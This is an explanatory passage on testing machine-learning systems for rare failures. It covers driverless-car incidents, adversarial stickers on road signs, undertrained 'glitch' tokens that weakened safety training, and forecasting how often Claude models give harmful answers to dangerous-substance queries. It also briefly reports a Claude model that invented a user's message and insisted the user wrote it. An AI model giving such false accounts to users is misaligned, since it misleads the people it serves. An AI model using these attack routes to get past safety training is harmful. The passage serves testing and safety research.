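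Nobody can check this storm against a real outcome, so the researchers relied on partial checks. A version of NeuralGCM with a finer grid and a different network produced a slightly weaker low of 929 hPa from the same starting state, so the storm isn't specific to one network. The cold air in the trough reached −22°C, which is 1°C colder than the lowest temperature for that date and hour in decades of balloon measurements at a nearby station. This is close to the range of past measurements and not obviously impossible.

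The model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast showed Fiona as much weaker than the real storm, and Hakim and Agrawal don't know how this affects the result. The method also doesn't estimate the storm's probability, so an insurer could use the storm to test its ability to absorb the losses, but not to price the risk.

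## Driverless cars in unforeseen situations

Unlike a weather model, a driverless car must act on its predictions within seconds. Its learned components label the objects around it and usually help to predict where they will go. Engineers write the rules for what the car does with this information, such as when to brake and when to ask a person for help. A strange input can therefore cause an accident through a learned component, a written rule or both.

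### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Most of the software's later classifications were based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

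| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
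| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's typical goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software ignored an object's previous positions whenever its classification changed. One position isn't enough to calculate a velocity, so after most changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a classification lasted slightly longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of these predictions put her in front of the car, although she was walking towards its lane.

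### Learned components and written rules

Learned components probably produced the wrong labels, since classifying objects from sensor data is a typical use of neural networks. A person walking beside a bicycle is an edge case that looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The NTSB accepted that a test system would make such errors, and criticised Uber for not protecting people from the consequences.

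Several design decisions made the errors more dangerous. Besides ignoring the woman's earlier positions, the software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Even with the right label, it could have predicted her path only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian.

The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Stopping from 44 mph within these limits takes about 41 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car began to slow down gradually. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software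 detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's built-in radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing centre, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The last safeguard was the operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

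The situation was rare, but Uber could have foreseen it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing between junctions, and their training covered such pedestrians.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also gradually removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is fairly good evidence that Uber fixed the faults behind this crash, but it doesn't show how the software would handle another unforeseen situation.

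### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software is designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. This feature hadn't caused the problem until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

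Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority. The recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations since the update.

One later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, whom Waymo was using as the test oracle, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix dealt with how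 the cars handled the risk of blocking the bus, so it could hardly have prevented this violation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. This doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Comparing the violation rates would require knowing how many school buses the cars met in each period.

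Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March. If true, this is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation. The first case Waymo identified, on 22 September 2025, didn't. The fix didn't end the violations, and it is uncertain how much it reduced them.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

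On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 unlit traffic lights that day, according to Waymo, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that the replies were late, and the waiting cars blocked the streets.

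A single dark traffic light was a known case for the software. The problem arose because thousands went dark at the same time, so tests with one car at one junction would not have revealed it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the outage and announces an update that would give the cars more information about regional power cuts and let them cross junctions with dark lights more decisively. The update may not be fully tested until the next large power cut.

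Waymo responded to two other faults by restricting where its cars could drive. Its software could allow a car to enter standing water on faster roads. A 2026 NHTSA recall notice describes tighter weather restrictions and new maps as a temporary remedy. Another NHTSA notice covers cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on a software fix. These restrictions reduce the risk but do not improve how the software handles standing water or construction zones.

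### Known and unknown scenarios

An international standard from 2022, ISO 21448, deals with cars that cause danger even though nothing in them has broken. A camera may work perfectly, for example, while the software misinterprets its pictures. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has shown that the car copes | The developer knows that the car may cause harm |
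| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car may cause harm, and nobody knows it |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. Testing can reveal an unknown unsafe scenario, and the developer can then change the software or keep the car out of that situation. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it does not require zero risk, because nobody can list all the unknown scenarios.

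The Tempe crash belongs in the known unsafe group because Uber trained its operators for pedestrians crossing between junctions, but its software couldn't predict such crossings. Finding other strange scenarios would not have helped if Uber had left this one unsolved. The city-wide power cut is closer to an unknown unsafe scenario because the queue of requests was apparently unknown, even though the individual junctions were known.

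A scenario that cars handle safely can also become unsafe again. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses without this fault, which a software update then introduced. A developer would therefore have to repeat old tests after each update, including tests of unchanged components.

### Related inputs

Metamorphic testing looks for unknown faults without needing the right answers. For example, the sine function satisfies

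sin(π − x) = sin x

for every x. A tester can run a sine program on both x and π − x and compare the results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one must be wrong.

The ninth-order Taylor polynomial for the sine stays close to it between −π and π, but outside that range it fails the test that sin(x) should equal sin(π − x). For x = 2π, the polynomial gives about 11.9 at 2π and −0.007 at −π. Passing the test doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a program that always returns zero also passes, as does one that returns twice the sine.

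DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests networks that calculate a steering angle from a picture of the road. It adds rain to the picture, for example, and checks the steering, which should hardly change because the road still bends in the same direction. It also adds fog and blur, changes the brightness, and shifts or rotates the picture. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three networks that had done well in a public driving competition.

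The steering angle doesn't have to stay exactly the same, because several slightly different angles may all be safe. DeepTest therefore reports an error only if

(human angle − network's angle on the altered picture)² > λ × average squared error on the original pictures

where λ sets how much deviation the tester allows. If the average squared error is 4 square degrees and λ is 5, the network may differ from the human driver by up to about 4.5 degrees. This version does use a recorded answer for the original picture, but nobody has to drive the same road again in the rain.

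The test assumes that the correct steering stays the same when an image is altered, which is not always true. Shifting a picture sideways can make the car appear closer to the edge of its lane, so the steering should change. Artificial rain may also lack the reflections and spray of a real wet road, so a network could pass the test and still fail in a storm.

A similar test might have exposed one of the faults in the Tempe software. A tester could record a pedestrian's movement, change only the label attached to her, and compare the predicted paths. The label can reasonably influence the prediction, but changing it shouldn't make the software discard the record of her movement.

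Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, reviewed 37 papers published up to January 2019. They described metamorphic testing as the most popular testing technique, but found too little evidence to compare how effective different techniques are. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 141 studies, and described the available testing tools as prototypes with weak experimental support.

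### Disagreement and neuron coverage

Differential testing is a form of pseudo-oracle, so it relies on disagreement between programs and misses any mistake they share. DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for inputs on which trained networks disagree. For classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Start with a picture that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Choose one network to push towards a different answer.
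3. Choose a unit that no test has activated so far, meaning that its output has never exceeded a set threshold.
4. Use the gradient to change the picture so that the chosen network becomes less confident in c, the others stay confident, and the unit's output rises.
5. Allow only changes that could plausibly occur, such as different lighting or a small object covering part of the lens.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the networks disagree, and save the picture.

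The search in step 4 tries to maximise

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂u(x)

where Fⱼ(x) is the chosen network's confidence in class c, the sum adds up the other networks' confidence in c, and u(x) is the output of the inactive unit. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

In one case, DeepXplore slightly darkened a picture of a road, and a steering network that had correctly turned left turned right instead, towards a guardrail. On average, DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find an error.

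Steps 3 and 4 also aim to increase neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test has activated. If tests have pushed 300 of a network's 1,000 units above the threshold, the coverage is 30%. The idea comes from code coverage in ordinary software testing, which is the share of lines of code that the tests have run. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because every input runs almost the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all the code of each network they tested but activated at most 34% of its units.

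Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that higher neuron coverage can make tests worse. They modified standard attacks on image classifiers to also search for pictures that activated more units. As coverage increased, the tests found fewer errors, the pictures looked less natural, and the networks' outputs became concentrated in fewer classes.

This is less surprising given that coverage only records, for each unit separately, whether it has ever been active. A few odd pictures might be enough to activate them all. But errors can depend on combinations of units, and even the small ACAS Xu networks have far too many of these to test.

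Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated another group's comparison with a larger network and more detailed pictures, and confirmed that gradient attacks found errors more effectively than coverage-guided tests. But retraining networks on the errors from gradient attacks did not repair the errors that coverage-guided tests had found. Coverage-guided tests may therefore find some faults that gradient attacks miss, even though the coverage score is a poor measure of test quality.

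### Searching for the most probable failure

Metamorphic and differential tests usually examine one image at a time, but a crash develops over several seconds. Developers can simulate whole journeys, but random simulations consist mostly of uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing trains a search program to cause a collision through the most probable sequence of events. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren and colleagues applied it to cars in 2018.

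Koren and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the search program chose how the pedestrians moved and how much noise affected the car's sensors, while the driving software responded as usual. The program received a penalty for each unlikely choice and a very large one if the simulation ended without a collision. In its ideal form, this search maximises

Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

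over all sequences that end in a collision, where p(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the disturbance aₜ in the situation sₜ. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best sequence is the most probable path to a failure.

For example, suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian makes a sudden leap, which has a probability of one in a million. It also crashes if six small sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of one in five. The six errors together have a probability of (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625, which makes them 64 times as probable as the leap. A tester looking for dramatic events could easily miss them.

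The most probable failure isn't always the most useful one to find. Corso and colleagues noted in 2019 that the method tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, and to produce collisions that no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of the car. When they added rules about proper driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures, including more that the car could have prevented.

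The simulator determines which failures the search can find. Many simulators save time by giving the driving software the correct position and label of every object. A search in such a simulator would not have found the Tempe failure, because the pedestrian's label would not have changed. A simulator without remote assistants would miss the wrong answer in Austin, and one with a single car would miss the backlog in San Francisco. The estimated probabilities also depend on the simulator's assumptions. If it treats sensor errors as independent when they occur together, a common failure can appear extremely rare.

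An attack on a Go program can be tested under the exact rules of the game, but no simulator describes a city that completely. If a simulated search finds no failures in a driverless car, that is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than people might infer from the number of simulated miles.

### How many miles are enough

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors, but serious crashes are so rare that it takes a very long time to measure their rate. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

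(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be 5% or less, which requires

n = ln(20)/p

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, applied this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

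Fleets are now large enough to make such distances practical. In its October 2025 notice on the school buses, NHTSA states that Waymo had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take just over two and a half years. But 100 million miles without a death would have proved little, because a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without one.

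The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep updating its software. The August 2025 release came weeks after Waymo had passed 100 million miles, and a fault introduced by that release couldn't have appeared in the earlier miles.

Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. They found two injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers in the same areas. If the true average were 26, the chance of two or fewer claims would be less than one in 500 million. Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

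Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team from Waymo, reached similar conclusions from 56.7 million miles of driving. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the team estimated human drivers would have had, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the comparisons are fair, because researchers have to estimate how often people would crash on the same streets at the same times, and many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported. Waymo also took part in both studies.

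The evidence makes it likely that these cars caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same roads, but it is much less informative about deaths. RAND's benchmark counts every death, whoever is to blame, and Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash by that standard. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died.

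A good average can also hide a specific fault. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so they would not appear in crash statistics. The formula requires far fewer trials here. Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars pass a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters. The company told CBS News that its cars have thousands of such encounters a week, so it could collect this evidence within a few months. Someone would have to check every encounter, because a count of citations would miss some violations.

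### Altered road signs

ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. An attacker can target a car through anything its sensors detect, including road signs, which are easy to reach. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. A human driver would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism and still stop.

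Some commercial systems have made similar mistakes. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with black tape. The camera system in some 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85 mph, and one of the cars began to accelerate. A newer version of the camera system did not make this mistake.

Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition of several commercial cars. One attack worked every time against one function of one system, but most were far less successful than earlier research had suggested. The researchers found that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore prevent the system from recognising it in any frame until the car has passed.

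Suppose that stickers hide a sign in 90% of frames and that the camera records 20 frames as the car passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the stickers hide the sign in every frame is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But remembering signs from frame to frame also helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that is recognised in only 10% of frames has about an 88% chance of being recognised at least once. Consecutive frames look much alike, so real errors aren't independent, and the actual chances could differ considerably from both figures.

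Maps offer another defence. Uber's test cars carried detailed maps that included road signs, and software with such a map can detect when a stop sign seems to have disappeared. The map cannot help with signs that appear temporarily, such as those at roadworks or the stop arm of a school bus.

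## Language models and rarely trained tokens

Every input to a language model consists of pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list, whereas no list could cover everything a driverless car's camera might record. Some tokens hardly ever appeared in the model's training data, and testers can find them by checking the whole list. Some failures, however, depend on how tokens combine, and there are far too many combinations to check. Researchers therefore estimate how often these failures will occur or train programs to search for them.

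### Tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The set of all possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a family of models with public parameters, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to its model card. A language model has an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. Embeddings start at random values, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters.

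Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adding each merged pair as a new token until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Developers usually do this separately from training the model, on a smaller body of text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if a string is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's training data, it gets its own token, but that token hardly ever appears in training.

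Merging also leaves fragments behind. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a token for the username TheNitromeFan and another for TheNitrome, which was an intermediate step in building the longer token. The tokenizer uses the longer token for the full name, so the shorter one appears only if somebody writes the name without "Fan".

In many models, a training step adjusts the input embeddings of only the tokens in that step's text. Training programs may also shrink all embeddings slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. Shrinking an unused embedding by 0.003% per step leaves about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. The embeddings of unused tokens therefore keep their random starting values or end up close to zero. Ordinary text can still contain these tokens, but training has done almost nothing to determine how the model responds to them.

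### SolidGoldMagikarp

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported anomalous tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely, sometimes insulting the user. The best known is SolidGoldMagikarp. Many of these tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next token. Several possible next tokens may have had almost equal scores, so that tiny rounding differences changed which one was chosen.

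A commenter on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, found a single source containing several of the strings, including TheNitromeFan and SolidGoldMagikarp. GPT-4 had a similar fault. Willison, a software developer, reports that it wrote strings such as "jndl" or "JDL" when told to repeat "davidjl". The token may come from the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum about counting. Those posts were presumably in the text used to build the vocabulary.

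### Scoring every token

Land and Bartolo turned this accidental discovery into a systematic test. They first exclude tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text and those that contain only part of a character. They then look for embeddings that seem to have barely changed during training. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding and treat those with the shortest as the most likely to be undertrained.

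Other models use the same embeddings for input and output, so this method doesn't work. A model calculates the score of each possible next token by multiplying its output embedding by an internal signal. Training lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens at every step, so even a token that never appears gets many small adjustments. Tokens that are never the right answer all get similar adjustments, and their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, and call the result u. They then calculate

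distance = 1 − (E · u) / (|E| |u|)

where E is a token's embedding. The distance is 0 if E and u point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small distance suggests that the token is also unused.

Because an odd embedding doesn't prove that the model will behave unexpectedly, Land and Bartolo prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using prompts that work reliably for normal tokens. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. This test avoids the oracle problem because the correct output is the token itself.

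| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 | 1.35% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
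| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |

The GPT-NeoX row supports the explanation that tokens fail because the text used to build the vocabulary differs from the text used to train the model. Its developers built the vocabulary from the model's training data, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo, a later model with the same tokenizer but different training data, had 175 failures among 993 candidates. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and SolidGoldMagikarp is a confirmed failure in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The count also depends on the particular model, since the two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size but very different results.

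OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token appeared in it. Their embedding scores correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 failures. Their earlier test of only the top 2% had found about 92% of these failures.

### Counts for newer models

*What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports about 936 very short embeddings in gpt-oss, just under 0.5% of its vocabulary. The count is based only on length, and a commenter on the article objected that length depends on several factors besides how often a token appeared in training. A repetition test would better show whether these tokens cause failures.

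In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models and found much higher failure rates, between 11.9% and 19.5%. The newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had the lowest rate, with 29,451 failures among 248,320 tokens. But a token fails this test if the model can't repeat it exactly, spell it out or count its characters. A model may know a token well and still miscount its letters, because it receives one embedding for the whole token. The length task alone accounted for 15% to 29% of the failures. Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 failing tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The higher figures therefore don't show that the problem has grown since 2024.

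Tang and colleagues also show that many failures come from the token itself rather than the text it represents. Their program replaces a failing token with a sequence of better-trained tokens that spell the same string. The model should treat the two versions alike, which is a metamorphic relation. For example, one model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the name was written as the single token "fortawesome". The replacement fixed 85% of the failing tokens without changing the model's parameters, and reduced the average failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%.

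Deleting the rule that creates a failing token is a much worse repair because it can also break normal tokens. For example, without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure", a token that had worked normally. On Qwen3.8-27B, deleting such rules fixed 41% of the failing tokens but broke so many normal ones that the overall failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

Rarely trained tokens are also part of a language model's attack surface, since anyone who can supply text can include them. They may also appear by accident in a product name or a piece of code. Tang and colleagues found that models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests containing such tokens before the repair and 6.1% after it. This suggests that the tokens can weaken safety training, although some unsafe answers don't depend on them.

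### A finite vocabulary and endless sentences

A tester can check every token because the vocabulary is finite. With three tasks per token, gpt-oss would need about 600,000 tests, and a developer could repair or block every failure. But the same vocabulary allows about 40 billion pairs of tokens and 10⁵³ sequences of ten. Although most of those sequences are gibberish, there are still far too many meaningful sentences to test.

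Common words can also cause strange behaviour. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 forum post, describes a short message that refers to text below it without including any. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded as if the user had sent the missing text, and later insisted that the user had written the content it invented. Tang and colleagues cite this post as a report of a glitch token, but every word in the message is ordinary, and checking tokens one at a time would not have revealed the fault.

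Testers therefore usually sample inputs. A sample of 10,000 random queries will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries, but ten million uses will produce ten such failures on average. By the formula for failure-free miles, testers would need about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

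In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with far fewer tests than ordinary sampling needs. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and chose rare output tokens as a harmless substitute for failures. The inputs were random sequences drawn from eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

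One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the output is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) the new one, the estimate is the average of

p(x)/q(x) × [1 if x produces the output, otherwise 0]

over inputs drawn from q. Suppose a model fails only when a particular token appears, which happens once in a million inputs. The tester makes the token appear in half of the inputs. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half of the tests fail, so the average is 10⁻⁶, the correct probability.

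In practice, the tester doesn't know which inputs cause the output. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raised the output's score, and made those tokens more common in the inputs they sampled. One version treated each position in the input separately. Another moved through the possible inputs by changing one token at a time, which allowed for interactions between tokens and worked better on the larger models. Both versions give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that produces the output.

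The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would take values that produce the rare output, without needing to find an input that produces it. The best version splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other. The 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate very small probabilities. But the method assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If the output requires extreme values of both parts and these tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

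Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton think extrapolation is worth developing because some rare inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input into what looks like a random number. No known method can find an input with a chosen hash in reasonable time, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

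In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tended to overestimate their probability. Their method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method keeps the internal signals that come closest to producing the output, creates variations of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. It doesn't need to find an actual input that produces the output, but it depends on a statistical model of which signals are plausible.

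As with forecasts of extreme weather, the ranking depends on the score. Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure favours caution. Parulekar and Liu's method did better than extrapolation on two of the three models when both kinds of error counted about equally, and nearly tied on the third. Extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were usually on the safe side.

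Wu and Hilton's score is also infinite when an estimate is zero. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu criticise this adjustment because nobody would know those probabilities in real use. Their score is finite at zero, so it doesn't need the adjustment.

All these experiments used small models and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a developer could block a dangerous token. The failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

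### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied a different method to full-sized Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the same query may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail because it shows how close a model came to failing on queries it handled correctly.

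They forecast the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from the highest values in a small test. The steps are as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of test queries above it.
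4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to a larger number of queries.

The fitted line has the form ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries above ψ and a is negative. The forecast for the worst of n queries is therefore

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting back gives p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and this is the pattern called Gumbel.

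For example, suppose the fitted line gives a score of −2.3 for the worst query in 100 and −2.0 for the worst in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.005% and 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.3 to the score, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is −1.4, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore indicate a serious risk even if every answer was safe.

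Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, rather than using only the highest, raised the average error to 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

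The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was a factor of 50, some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. It did better with larger tests, and 86% of its forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

A smaller experiment repeatedly sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to measure how often it gave a harmful answer that was at all useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This test is more realistic, but sampling many responses to each query takes a lot of compute.

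Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer.

The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. This assumption could fail if people start using the model for new purposes, or if attackers change their queries after seeing how it responds. Jones and colleagues did not test either case. Their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while a popular model may receive billions a day.

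The ten highest scores may not reveal every cause of failure, even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose one query in ten million contains a rarely trained token that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not include that token, so the ten highest scores would all come from other causes. The fitted line could match those scores perfectly and still miss the failure, because the data don't determine how the curve continues. The same is true of a network fitted to part of a sine wave.

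### Attackers trained together with their targets

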